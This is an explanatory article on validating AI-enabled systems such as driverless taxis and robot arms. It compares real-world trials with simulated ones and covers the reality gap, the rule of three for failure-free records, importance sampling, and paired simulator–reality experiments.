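# Real-world and simulated deployment of AI-enabled systems: comparing and combining the evidence

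## Real and simulated deployment, and what lies between them

Developers can try out an AI-enabled system, such as a driverless car or a medical chatbot, in two basic ways. They can run it in the real setting where they intend it to work, with real people, objects and consequences, which is called in vivo deployment. Or they can run all or part of it in a computer model of that setting, which is called in silico deployment. Either way, the trial covers some portion of the system's operational domain, the range of conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) in which it should work. A driverless taxi's operational domain might be the streets of one city, day and night, in any weather except snow.

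Real trials are more credible than simulated ones, but they are slow and expensive and can hurt people. Simulated trials are cheap and developers can run them in enormous numbers, but the computer model may represent the world inaccurately. Most practical testing mixes real parts with simulated ones.

### Where the words come from

The vocabulary comes from biology. In vivo is Latin for "within the living", and biologists use it for experiments on whole organisms, including clinical trials on people. In vitro, "in glass", covers work on cells or molecules outside the body. In silico is mock Latin for "in silicon", the material of computer chips. Its earliest known use is in computer scientist Christopher Langton's 1987 announcement of a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. Medical researchers now use it too. *Artificial Intelligence for In Silico Clinical Trials* (2022) describes trials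 that test whether a treatment is safe and works by using virtual cohorts in place of living patients.

Software researchers define "in silico" more strictly. Dorner and Mendez (2025), in *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network*, sort experiments by their subjects and setting, and reserve the term for those in which software simulates both. The related term "in virtuo" usually means that real people act in a simulated setting. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system live inside a simulated sandbox and report what they did next.

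The biological terms "in vivo" and "in silico" fit AI a little awkwardly, because a language model runs on silicon whether it is answering a person or a program. The distinction therefore has to depend on the system's surroundings. A chatbot is in vivo when it answers a real patient and in silico when it answers a program that imitates one.

### Why testing the model is not enough

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, defines an AI-enabled system as a computer system that uses AI techniques for tasks such as image analysis or autonomous control. For questions of safety, it makes sense to use a wider definition that includes the trained model, the hardware and other software it works with, the people who use it and the place where it operates. The National Academies call for validation of "all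 systems, not just the AI components". This is necessary because, as Cody explains in *OT&E Takeaways on Credentialing Machine Learning* (2023), the properties of the AI and those of the system depend on each other.

Suppose a driverless taxi uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images, and its developers find that the network misses one pedestrian in a hundred when tested on stored photographs. The taxi's tracking software can bridge misses on single, scattered video frames, but if glare from low sun makes the network miss a pedestrian for thirty frames in a row, the taxi may hit someone. The outcome also depends on factors that the photographs don't capture, such as the taxi's speed, its brakes and whether a remote operator is paying attention.

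The National Academies explain that scores from training describe performance relative to the training data, and that they hold in operation only if those data represent the conditions of deployment. The data should be sound, meaning that every sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete, meaning that the samples cover everything the system could encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because conditions keep changing and data on rare events are hard to collect.

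A test of the model alone is therefore a component test, useful in the same way as a bench test of a brake pad. It is neither in vivo nor in silico deployment, because there is no setting, real or simulated, that the model's output could affect.

### Six parts of a test

The labels "real" and "simulated" are often too coarse for a whole experiment. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, split a driving test into six components:

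- scenario: the road and the environmental conditions
- actors: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and how they behave
- perception: the sensors and the observations they deliver
- localization: the estimate of the car's own position and state
- actuation: steering, brakes, throttle and the way the vehicle moves
- control: the driving software and the computer that runs it

Each component can be real while those around it are simulated. A component can also mix the two, as when software inserts a virtual pedestrian into a live camera image. Lambertenghi and colleagues class recordings as real content but note their source separately, because processing old footage does not involve driving a car.

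### From the simulator to the street

Suppose the taxi has to respond to a child who runs out from behind a parked van. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer connected to a simulator, which supplies the street, the van, the child and the car's own motion. The developers can repeat the case with the child a metre closer, at dusk or in rain, and run thousands of variations overnight.

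Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the computer that will be installed in the taxi, but still with simulated inputs. It can expose timing and power faults. For example, code that triggers the brakes promptly on a workstation may trigger them a tenth of a second late on the car's chip. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes the method as particularly helpful for systems where such delays matter.

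In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical taxi drives on a test bench or an empty road while software supplies some or all of its surroundings. The tyres and brakes are now real, but the child is still virtual. The mix of real and simulated parts varies. Among the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe, AD-VILS combines physical motion, localization and control with simulated perception inputs, whereas Sim-on-Wheels also uses real sensors and adds only virtual road users. An engineer worried about sun glare on a particular camera would learn much more from Sim-on-Wheels.

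On a test track everything is physical, but the developers stage it. A dummy on a rail stands in for a child. It follows the same path every time, which makes the test repeatable, but it never hesitates or steps back as a child might on noticing the car.

In log replay, developers feed new software sensor data recorded on earlier drives, so the streets and pedestrians are real. But the recording cannot respond to what the software does. If the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the data still follows the recorded car's position and no longer matches where the new software would have put the car. Developers can instead use the recordings to build a simulator that generates new views, but a close match with the original footage does not establish that the simulator is accurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

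This is the difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing. In a closed loop, the system's actions change its surroundings, which supply its next input. In an open loop, its actions don't affect its later inputs. Software-in-the-loop testing is normally closed-loop even though the street is simulated, while replaying logs recorded on a real street is open-loop. A fixed set of recordings may be enough to check whether a detector finds children at dusk, but showing that the taxi will stop in time requires closed-loop testing.

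Silent running, also called shadow mode, is an open-loop test in live traffic. A human or an older version of the software drives the taxi, while the new software receives the same sensor data and computes commands that don't control the taxi. Developers then study the moments when those commands differed from the driver's. They can test the new software in current, natural conditions at little extra risk, but they can't observe what would have happened if it had been driving.

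In a limited release, the new software takes control, perhaps of a few taxis in one district, in daylight, with a safety driver at the wheel. Full release removes these restrictions, and the taxis operate across their whole operational domain. Most projects go through these stages more than once, because the software usually returns to the simulator after a change.

The table gives a typical arrangement for each step, though individual tests differ.

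| Step | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | real software, substitute computer | closed |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | real | closed |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real or simulated | simulated | varies | real | real | real | closed |
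| Test track | real, staged | dummies or staged traffic | real | real | real | real | closed |
| Log replay | recorded | recorded | recorded | recorded | recorded | real software | open |
| Silent running | real | real | real | real | real, under another driver | real, commands unused | open |
| Limited release | real, narrow range | real | real | real | real | real, often supervised | closed |
| Full release | real | real | real | real | real | real | closed |

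Simulation works best for rare and dangerous cases, which developers can repeat exactly and run in parallel. The National Academies point out that it is also the only way to get data on events that have not yet happened. Its drawback is the work of building the model, checking it against reality and keeping it up to date. Real-world deployment can reveal things that nobody thought to model, but it exposes the public to the failures that the test is meant to find. Developers may also have to gather the evidence again after they change the software.

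### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It can arise in any of the six components. For example, spray may scatter a laser sensor's beam in a way the simulator does not model, or simulated pedestrians may be more attentive than real ones. For systems that people talk to, much of the gap comes from the users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between a model's performance in optimized test conditions and its outcomes with real people in real contexts. It uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people express their needs, interpret the output and act on it.

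When a test ends in a pass or a fail, the gap between simulation and reality can produce two kinds of error. A missed failure passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm does the reverse. To count either, developers need paired runs, which test the same system on the same case in both settings. A missed failure can put a dangerous taxi on the street, while a false alarm makes engineers look for a fault that exists only in the simulator. A stricter pass mark should reduce missed failures but cause more false alarms, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report both. Simulated and real results can also disagree because some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice, which is a separate problem from the gap.

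Fidelity and validity are separate properties of a simulator, so a more lifelike simulator is not always more trustworthy. Fidelity is how closely the simulator reproduces a chosen property of the real setting, such as the look of wet asphalt or the delay in a sensor. Validity is whether a simulated result supports the particular real-world conclusion that someone draws from it. More realistic asphalt may not change the taxi's behaviour, but a timing error of a twentieth of a second amounts to about 70 centimetres at 50 km/h, which can be the difference between stopping short of the child and hitting her. For a claim about braking, a crude simulator with accurate timing could therefore be more valid than a lifelike one with timing errors.

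Validity also depends on the decision at hand. A team looking only for bugs can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, but a team estimating the accident rate needs scenarios in the proportions in which they occur on the road. A collection of deliberately difficult cases will not have those proportions, however realistic each case is.

Dorner and Mendez discuss a 2018 framework for software research that classes simulation as non-empirical because the researcher observes nothing new about people or systems in the outside world. They reply that researchers build simulation models from real observations, that laboratory experiments also simplify the world, and that climate scientists treat simulation as a first-class method. The reply seems right, but the objection still has some force for safety claims, because a simulator works out the consequences of what its makers put into it. Those consequences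 can be surprising and useful, but a hazard outside the model will not appear however often the simulation runs.

### The military origin of the question

The problem of combining real and simulated results took its present form in US military testing. A new system goes through contractor testing, developmental testing and operational testing, which is meant to come closest to use in the field. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) observes that different organizations run these phases, with different objectives and at different levels of fidelity. Traditional equipment could go through the phases in sequence, often without returning to earlier ones. A system with machine learning can change between development and fielding, so an early result may no longer describe the system soldiers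 receive. The contractor may also withhold its training data, and security rules can prevent the military from sharing its own.

Seif and colleagues take five themes from *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) by Laura Freeman, a statistician at Virginia Tech and one of their co-authors. One theme is that "integrating information from disparate data sources requires methods". They illustrate this with a drone that detects people and vehicles on video. They vary the fidelity by blurring the footage, by filming with a cheap drone and then a better one, and by comparing video-game scenes with film from a war zone. All the results belong to one "body of evidence", but someone still has to work out what each result implies about the finished system in operation.

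Progress inside the Pentagon has been slow. *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, 2024), a review of the research programme, reports that the test phases and the simulation work can run separately, and that testers typically cannot combine data from different phases. Simulation is often an afterthought and relies on a model developed for another purpose. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report to the Pentagon's operational test office, describes work on Bayesian methods to join the phases. The 2024 review adds a routine, "predict, live test, refine", in which testers forecast a live result by simulation, run the live test and correct the simulator. The forecast counts as a check only if the simulator's makers have not already used that live test for tuning.

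## How much a run of successes proves, on the road and in a simulator

Suppose a driverless taxi completes 1,000 test trips without a crash. Its crash rate might be zero, but a taxi that crashes once in 5,000 trips on average would also have about an 82% chance of completing 1,000 trips safely. A clean record therefore only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and more trials without a failure lower that limit.

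### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the taxi fails on any one trip. The probability that it completes a trip is 1 − p and, if the trips are independent, the probability that it completes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

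p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a taxi completes n trips without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean trips the limit is 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million clean trips. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The 95% confidence means that a taxi with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular taxi is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good the taxi was likely to be before the test.

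In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. They treated each mile as a trial and took American drivers as the standard. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Fleets have since grown well beyond the 55 cars that Google was then testing, so they can cover the same distance sooner.

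Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. These figures are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Human drivers would have about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

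The required distances grow once the calculation allows for failures. A fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate its death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles if it were 20% safer and 215 billion if it were only 5% safer. Earlier grounds for confidence in the car can shorten the distance. An example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) takes them into account and reduces the 275 million miles in *Driving to Safety* to 69 million.

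Aircraft engineers met the same problem earlier. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Large fleets can need failure rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

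### What the rule assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, a constant probability of failure, and test conditions that match later use. Driving tends to violate all three requirements.

Failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead to a series of mistakes, an initial error can corrupt the software's internal state, and the surroundings can become steadily more demanding. As an extreme case, suppose conditions change every 100 miles and the taxi either copes with a whole stretch or fails throughout it. Then a million miles contain only 10,000 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 100 times higher than the rule of three would give. Salako and Zhao also find situations in which a record with some failures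 justifies more confidence than a clean one. Isolated failures can be evidence against clustering, whereas a clean record may only mean that the taxi hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails.

The choice of what to count as a trial matters for the same reason. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let the car continue or to intervene. They count each decision as a trial, but acknowledge that treating the trials as independent is only an approximation, since successive decisions may concern the same obstacle a moment later. They also find that if a log records that the monitor failed, but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger, an assessor may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

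Developers also keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but uses ten versions of the software for equal distances. The latest version has driven only 27.5 million miles, and on that evidence alone its death rate could be ten times the human one. The earlier miles count as evidence for the latest version only if the developers can argue that the changes did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

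Finally, the test has to resemble later use. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, remarked on a mailing list that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads is weak evidence of how safely a car will drive in a city in winter. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock give 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, well above the 2013 figure.

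### Why more simulated runs are not enough

Since simulated trips are so cheap, simulation looks like the obvious solution. To see how much it can prove, draw a case at random from the operational domain and imagine running it both in the simulator and on the road. If the taxi fails on the road, then either it also failed in the simulator or the case is a missed failure. The cases in which it fails in both settings cannot outnumber those in which it fails in the simulator. Therefore

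real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of missed failures

Each rate is a share of all the cases drawn. (Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the right-hand side would make the two sides equal. Leaving it out is the cautious choice.)

Now suppose the taxi completes 30 million simulated trips without failing. By the rule of three, its simulated failure rate is at most one in ten million, and ten times as many clean trips would lower that to one in 100 million. But the extra trips provide no information about failures the simulator misses, because it records them as successes. If the simulator omits glare from low sun, and glare causes a crash once in 50,000 real trips, the real crash rate is at least one in 50,000 however many simulated trips the developers run.

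Paired runs can reveal missed failures, but each one includes a real run. To show by plain random pairing that missed failures occur in at most one case in a million, the developers need about three million paired runs with no missed failures. The real trips in those runs would be enough to estimate the taxi's failure rate directly, so the simulator would not reduce the number of real trips needed. If the taxi had no failures at all on those trips, the rule of three would give a limit of one in a million. If it had failures that the simulator had predicted, the rate could still be estimated from the real trips alone.

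The limits on the simulated failure rate and on missed failures each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be up to 10%. Reducing that to 5% by allowing each limit a 2.5% chance of being wrong raises the number of paired runs needed from 3 million to about 3.7 million.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, work through a similar problem with more common events. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91% but hardly reduces the uncertainty, nearly all of which comes from the 500 road scenarios. An improved simulator then meets the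 requirement, and 50,000 runs of it produce a near-miss rate of 2.83% (95% interval about 2.7% to 3.0%).

That narrow interval describes the simulator. The road scenarios alone give a rate of 3.4%, with an interval from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The check is even weaker when failures are rarer. If the car had no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two results would agree perfectly, but the real crash rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small real sample can "certify" a simulator that happens to be wrong in the same way as the sample.

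### Ways to get by with fewer real runs

Developers have several replies to this argument. Each replaces some of the real runs with an assumption, so its value depends on how well the developers can support that assumption by other means.

One proposal is to concentrate the paired runs on hard cases. Suppose that hard cases make up 1% of trips and that the simulator never misses a failure in the other 99%. The developers then need to show only that missed failures occur in at most one hard case in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 paired runs instead of three million. But checking the assumption about the other 99% by random pairing would again take about three million runs. The developers also need a way to recognize hard cases. If they use the simulator to pick them, they may overlook the missed failures they are looking for.

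Concentrating on hard cases works much better for finding faults than for proving that few remain. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) describes tests on a robot arm and a small racing car. A failure predictor built from simulation alone was 11% accurate on one and 36% on the other. Adding a limited number of runs on the real machines raised this to 89% and 100%. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that treats simulated results as biased hints, uses them to choose real tests, and corrects them as the real results arrive. Its stated aim is to discover varied failures, not to estimate an overall rate. Hard cases aren't always the best choice even for removing faults. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a single fault spread evenly across all types of scenario, hard cases beat ordinary driving only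 if they trigger the fault more often.

Another proposal is to validate the components separately and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the taxi's camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its laser sensor also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each sensor could replace millions of tests of the taxi. But if half of each sensor's misses involve the same pedestrians, because heavy spray hides them from both, then both sensors miss one pedestrian in 2,000, which is 500 times the calculated rate.

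Butler and Finelli examined this reasoning for aircraft software in which three separately written programs vote on each output. If each program runs once per second and fails once in a million executions, independence implies a system failure rate of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, that rate could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Demonstrating independence by experiment requires showing that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes as much testing as the whole system would. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues similarly consider an overall error rate for the perception component of a machine-learning system sufficient only if its failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere.

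Component tests can still show where a simulator is inadequate. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue that sensing, timing and physical contact each need their own validation, and that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on.

The most convincing reply relies on known physics, because physics adds knowledge that doesn't come from the trials. Engineers know how stopping distance depends on speed and grip, so they can measure it at a few speeds on a few surfaces and calculate the rest, and nobody would ask for three million emergency stops to confirm the result.

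Unlike a brake, the driving software can respond to a small change in input with a completely different output. Littlewood and Strigini explain that digital systems are discontinuous in this way, and that they fail because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A slight error in a simulated image might therefore make the software mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. There are also no established equations for what a child will do on seeing the taxi. Physics can justify trusting the simulator on braking, but the developers need other evidence about perception and other people's behaviour.

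*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes an existing statistical method that explicitly assumes a maximum size for the reality gap and adds it to the simulated result. The resulting limit is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and a more cautious assumption makes the limit looser. The paper also discusses alternatives, such as measuring the gap with paired real and simulated runs. These can be expensive, and they are impossible where no real case corresponds reliably to a simulated one.

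Simulation can also reduce the number of real runs needed by improving the system before it reaches the road. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), the amount of real operation required to approve a new control policy depends on the policy's slack, which is roughly how far its real performance lies inside the permitted limit. A policy that passes a stricter limit in a simulator close to reality should have more slack, so the real test can finish sooner.

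### Oversampling dangerous cases

Estimating even the simulated failure rate can take a huge number of runs if failures are rare. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives ten million as the number of runs needed to estimate a probability of one in 1,000 with a relative error of 1%. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the number grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

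Importance sampling reduces this cost. The developers simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then weight each result to correct for the oversampling. Let f(x) be the probability of case x on the road and g(x) the probability with which the developers draw it. After N runs,

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that failed

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, when f and g cover the same cases. The best g would draw only cases that lead to failure, in proportion to their frequency on the road. Developers would need to know those cases already to construct this g, but they can try to approximate it.

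Suppose a child runs out in front of the taxi on one trip in 1,000, and the simulated taxi hits the child in 2% of these cases and never crashes otherwise. The simulated crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 per million trips. In 100,000 ordinary simulated trips, the developers would expect two crashes, too few for a useful estimate. If they made a child run out in half of the trips, they would expect 1,000 crashes. They would weight each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate would be 1,000 × 0.002/100,000, again 20 per million. Its relative standard error, a measure of random variation, is about 3%, compared with about 70% for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million simulated trips to match that precision.

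The weights depend on the assumed frequency of one child per 1,000 trips. If the true frequency is three per 1,000, the real crash rate is three times the estimate, even if the simulator is otherwise perfect. The standard error stays at 3% because it doesn't account for error in the assumed frequency. The table shows what happens if the simulator also makes braking too easy and the real taxi hits the child in 5% of cases.

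| Situation | Child runs out, per 1,000 trips | Crashes per 100 such cases | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong frequency | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Wrong braking | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 5 | 150 |

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) includes this dependence in its definition of risk, which is the probability of a dangerous event under a stated distribution of traffic. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) also notes that estimating a risk rate for natural traffic requires reliable data on natural driving. These data are easier to collect than data on crashes. About 100,000 recorded trips should contain around 100 cases of a child running out, enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly 10%, but only a couple of crashes at the simulated rate. A modest amount of real driving can therefore provide the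 frequencies that importance sampling needs, but importance sampling can't correct errors in how the simulator models braking.

### Random error, model error and missing cases

These examples involve different kinds of error. Random error comes from the limited number of runs, and more runs or better sampling will reduce it. Model error comes from wrong frequencies, wrong physics or unrealistic behaviour, and developers have to correct it with measurements from outside the simulator. The simulator may also leave out some cases because nobody thought of them.

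Importance sampling can't correct for cases missing from the simulator. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states that g, the distribution from which test cases are drawn, must be above zero wherever an accident can happen. If the simulator has no mattresses falling off lorries, the developers never draw that case, so they have no result to reweight.

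Real driving can at least indicate how common such cases are. If the developers examine n representative trips and find nothing that the simulator leaves out, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the frequency of trips with missing cases. They can do this in silent running. But a limit of one in a million would again take three million trips, and they would probably find some missing cases among them.

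Suppose that in 100,000 trips the developers find 12 situations missing from the simulator, each seen only once. They can add all 12, but the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, suggests that about 12 of the next 100,000 trips will also contain something new. They can't simulate these new situations in advance, yet the taxi would have to handle all but about one in 120 of them safely to keep the resulting crashes below one per million trips.

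## Experiments that run the same system in a simulator and in reality

A few dozen paired runs in a simulator and in reality can show where the simulator is inaccurate, but doing enough of them to prove that it almost never misses a failure would be too expensive. Researchers have carried out many paired experiments, mostly with cars and robot arms.

The simulated and real runs need the same starting conditions and the same definition of success. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm handles soft toys and rope. The operators laid an image of the simulated scene over the live camera picture so they could place each real object in the same starting position. People judged whether the real runs succeeded, while a program judged the simulated ones from the exact positions of the objects.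 If they judged a toy's protruding foot differently, the disagreement would look like a reality gap.

Chance causes disagreements too. Suppose the taxi fails a certain case half the time in reality. Even a perfect simulator, which also failed it half the time, would disagree with reality on half of the paired runs. Researchers therefore need to repeat the real runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

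### Agreement case by case

Suppose the developers run the taxi once on each of 100 cases in both settings, with these results.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 80 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 5 |

The two settings agree on 85 of 100 cases, but a simulator that passed every case would agree with reality on 90. The breakdown is more informative than this total because it shows that the simulator missed five of the ten real failures, and that ten of the 15 failures it produced were false alarms. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish the full breakdown and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark, where a small error in the simulator can change the result.

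### Agreement on scores and rankings

Developers often want to know which of several versions of a system is best, so many experiments compare overall scores. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which shows how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. For simulated scores x and real scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

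A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the systems. If there are n systems without ties, and d is the difference between a system's rank in simulation and its rank in reality,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Neither measure checks whether the scores themselves are right. Suppose the developers test four versions of the taxi's software.

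| Version | Failures per 1,000 runs in simulation | Failures per 1,000 runs in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 15 |
| B | 4 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 30 |
| D | 8 | 40 |

Here r and ρ both equal 1, and the simulator correctly identifies the best version, but it understates every failure rate by a factor of five. If the rule were to release any version with fewer than ten failures per 1,000 runs, all four would qualify in simulation and none in reality.

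*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests software for a surgical robot, also uses the mean bias error, the average of the simulated score minus the real one. In the table it is −21 failures per 1,000 runs, which shows directly that the simulator understates failures. The mean can still be zero if the simulator overstates failures for one version and understates them for another. Developers can correct for a stable bias, and methods such as Sim2Val and SureSim use paired runs for this kind of estimation.

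In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out that rank correlation can also mislead, because it ignores how much the swapped robots differ in performance. Suppose three robots succeed in 80%, 78% and 40% of real trials. The rank correlation (ρ) is 0.5 whether a simulator swaps the first two or the last two. The first swap does little harm because those robots are almost equally good, but the second may lead someone to choose a robot that is 38 percentage points worse.

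Li and colleagues therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, they take the largest real difference in score between it and any system that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. They then average these values over all the systems, and a lower average is better. The harmless swap gives (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.013, and the harmful one gives (0 + 0.38 + 0.38)/3, or about 0.25.

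This measure has a weakness too, because it can give a useless simulator a moderate score. If almost every system fails in the simulator, the systems tie, and the formula penalizes only the weaker system in each tied pair. It therefore makes sense to report r as well.

### A small car with four kinds of test

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examines which part of a simulator causes simulated and real results to differ. The researchers used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, which drove around indoor tracks with obstacles. They also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its tracks.

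The study tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with the depth sensor, planned a path around them and steered along it.

Each system drove in up to four ways: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop with fully simulated sensor data, mixed reality, and ordinary driving with real obstacles. In mixed-reality tests, the car used its real sensors, and software inserted virtual objects into their data. The easy track had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard track had one on a bend and another just after it. A third track was in a different room, with a cluttered background absent from the camera network's training data.

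The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| System and track | Reality | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
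| Modular system, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The car failed in 7 of 29 real runs (24%) and 5 of 29 fully simulated runs (17%). These totals are similar, but no combination of system and track failed both in reality and in full simulation. The camera network failed on the hard track in full simulation but not in reality. The simulator did not reproduce the network's real failures in the new room or the modular system's real failures on the hard track. The mixed-reality failures occurred in the same combinations as the real ones, and equally often.

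The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further, and its left turns were 45% tighter. But these errors can't explain the camera network's false alarms, because the network still failed every time on the hard track in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which used the real car's movement. The likely cause is the images. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93.

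To check what caused the modular system's real-world failures, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs on the hard track, both in reality and in simulation, and the typical distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner could therefore handle the track, and the real failures came from obstacles that the depth sensor detected late. The simulated sensor was too good to reproduce these failures.

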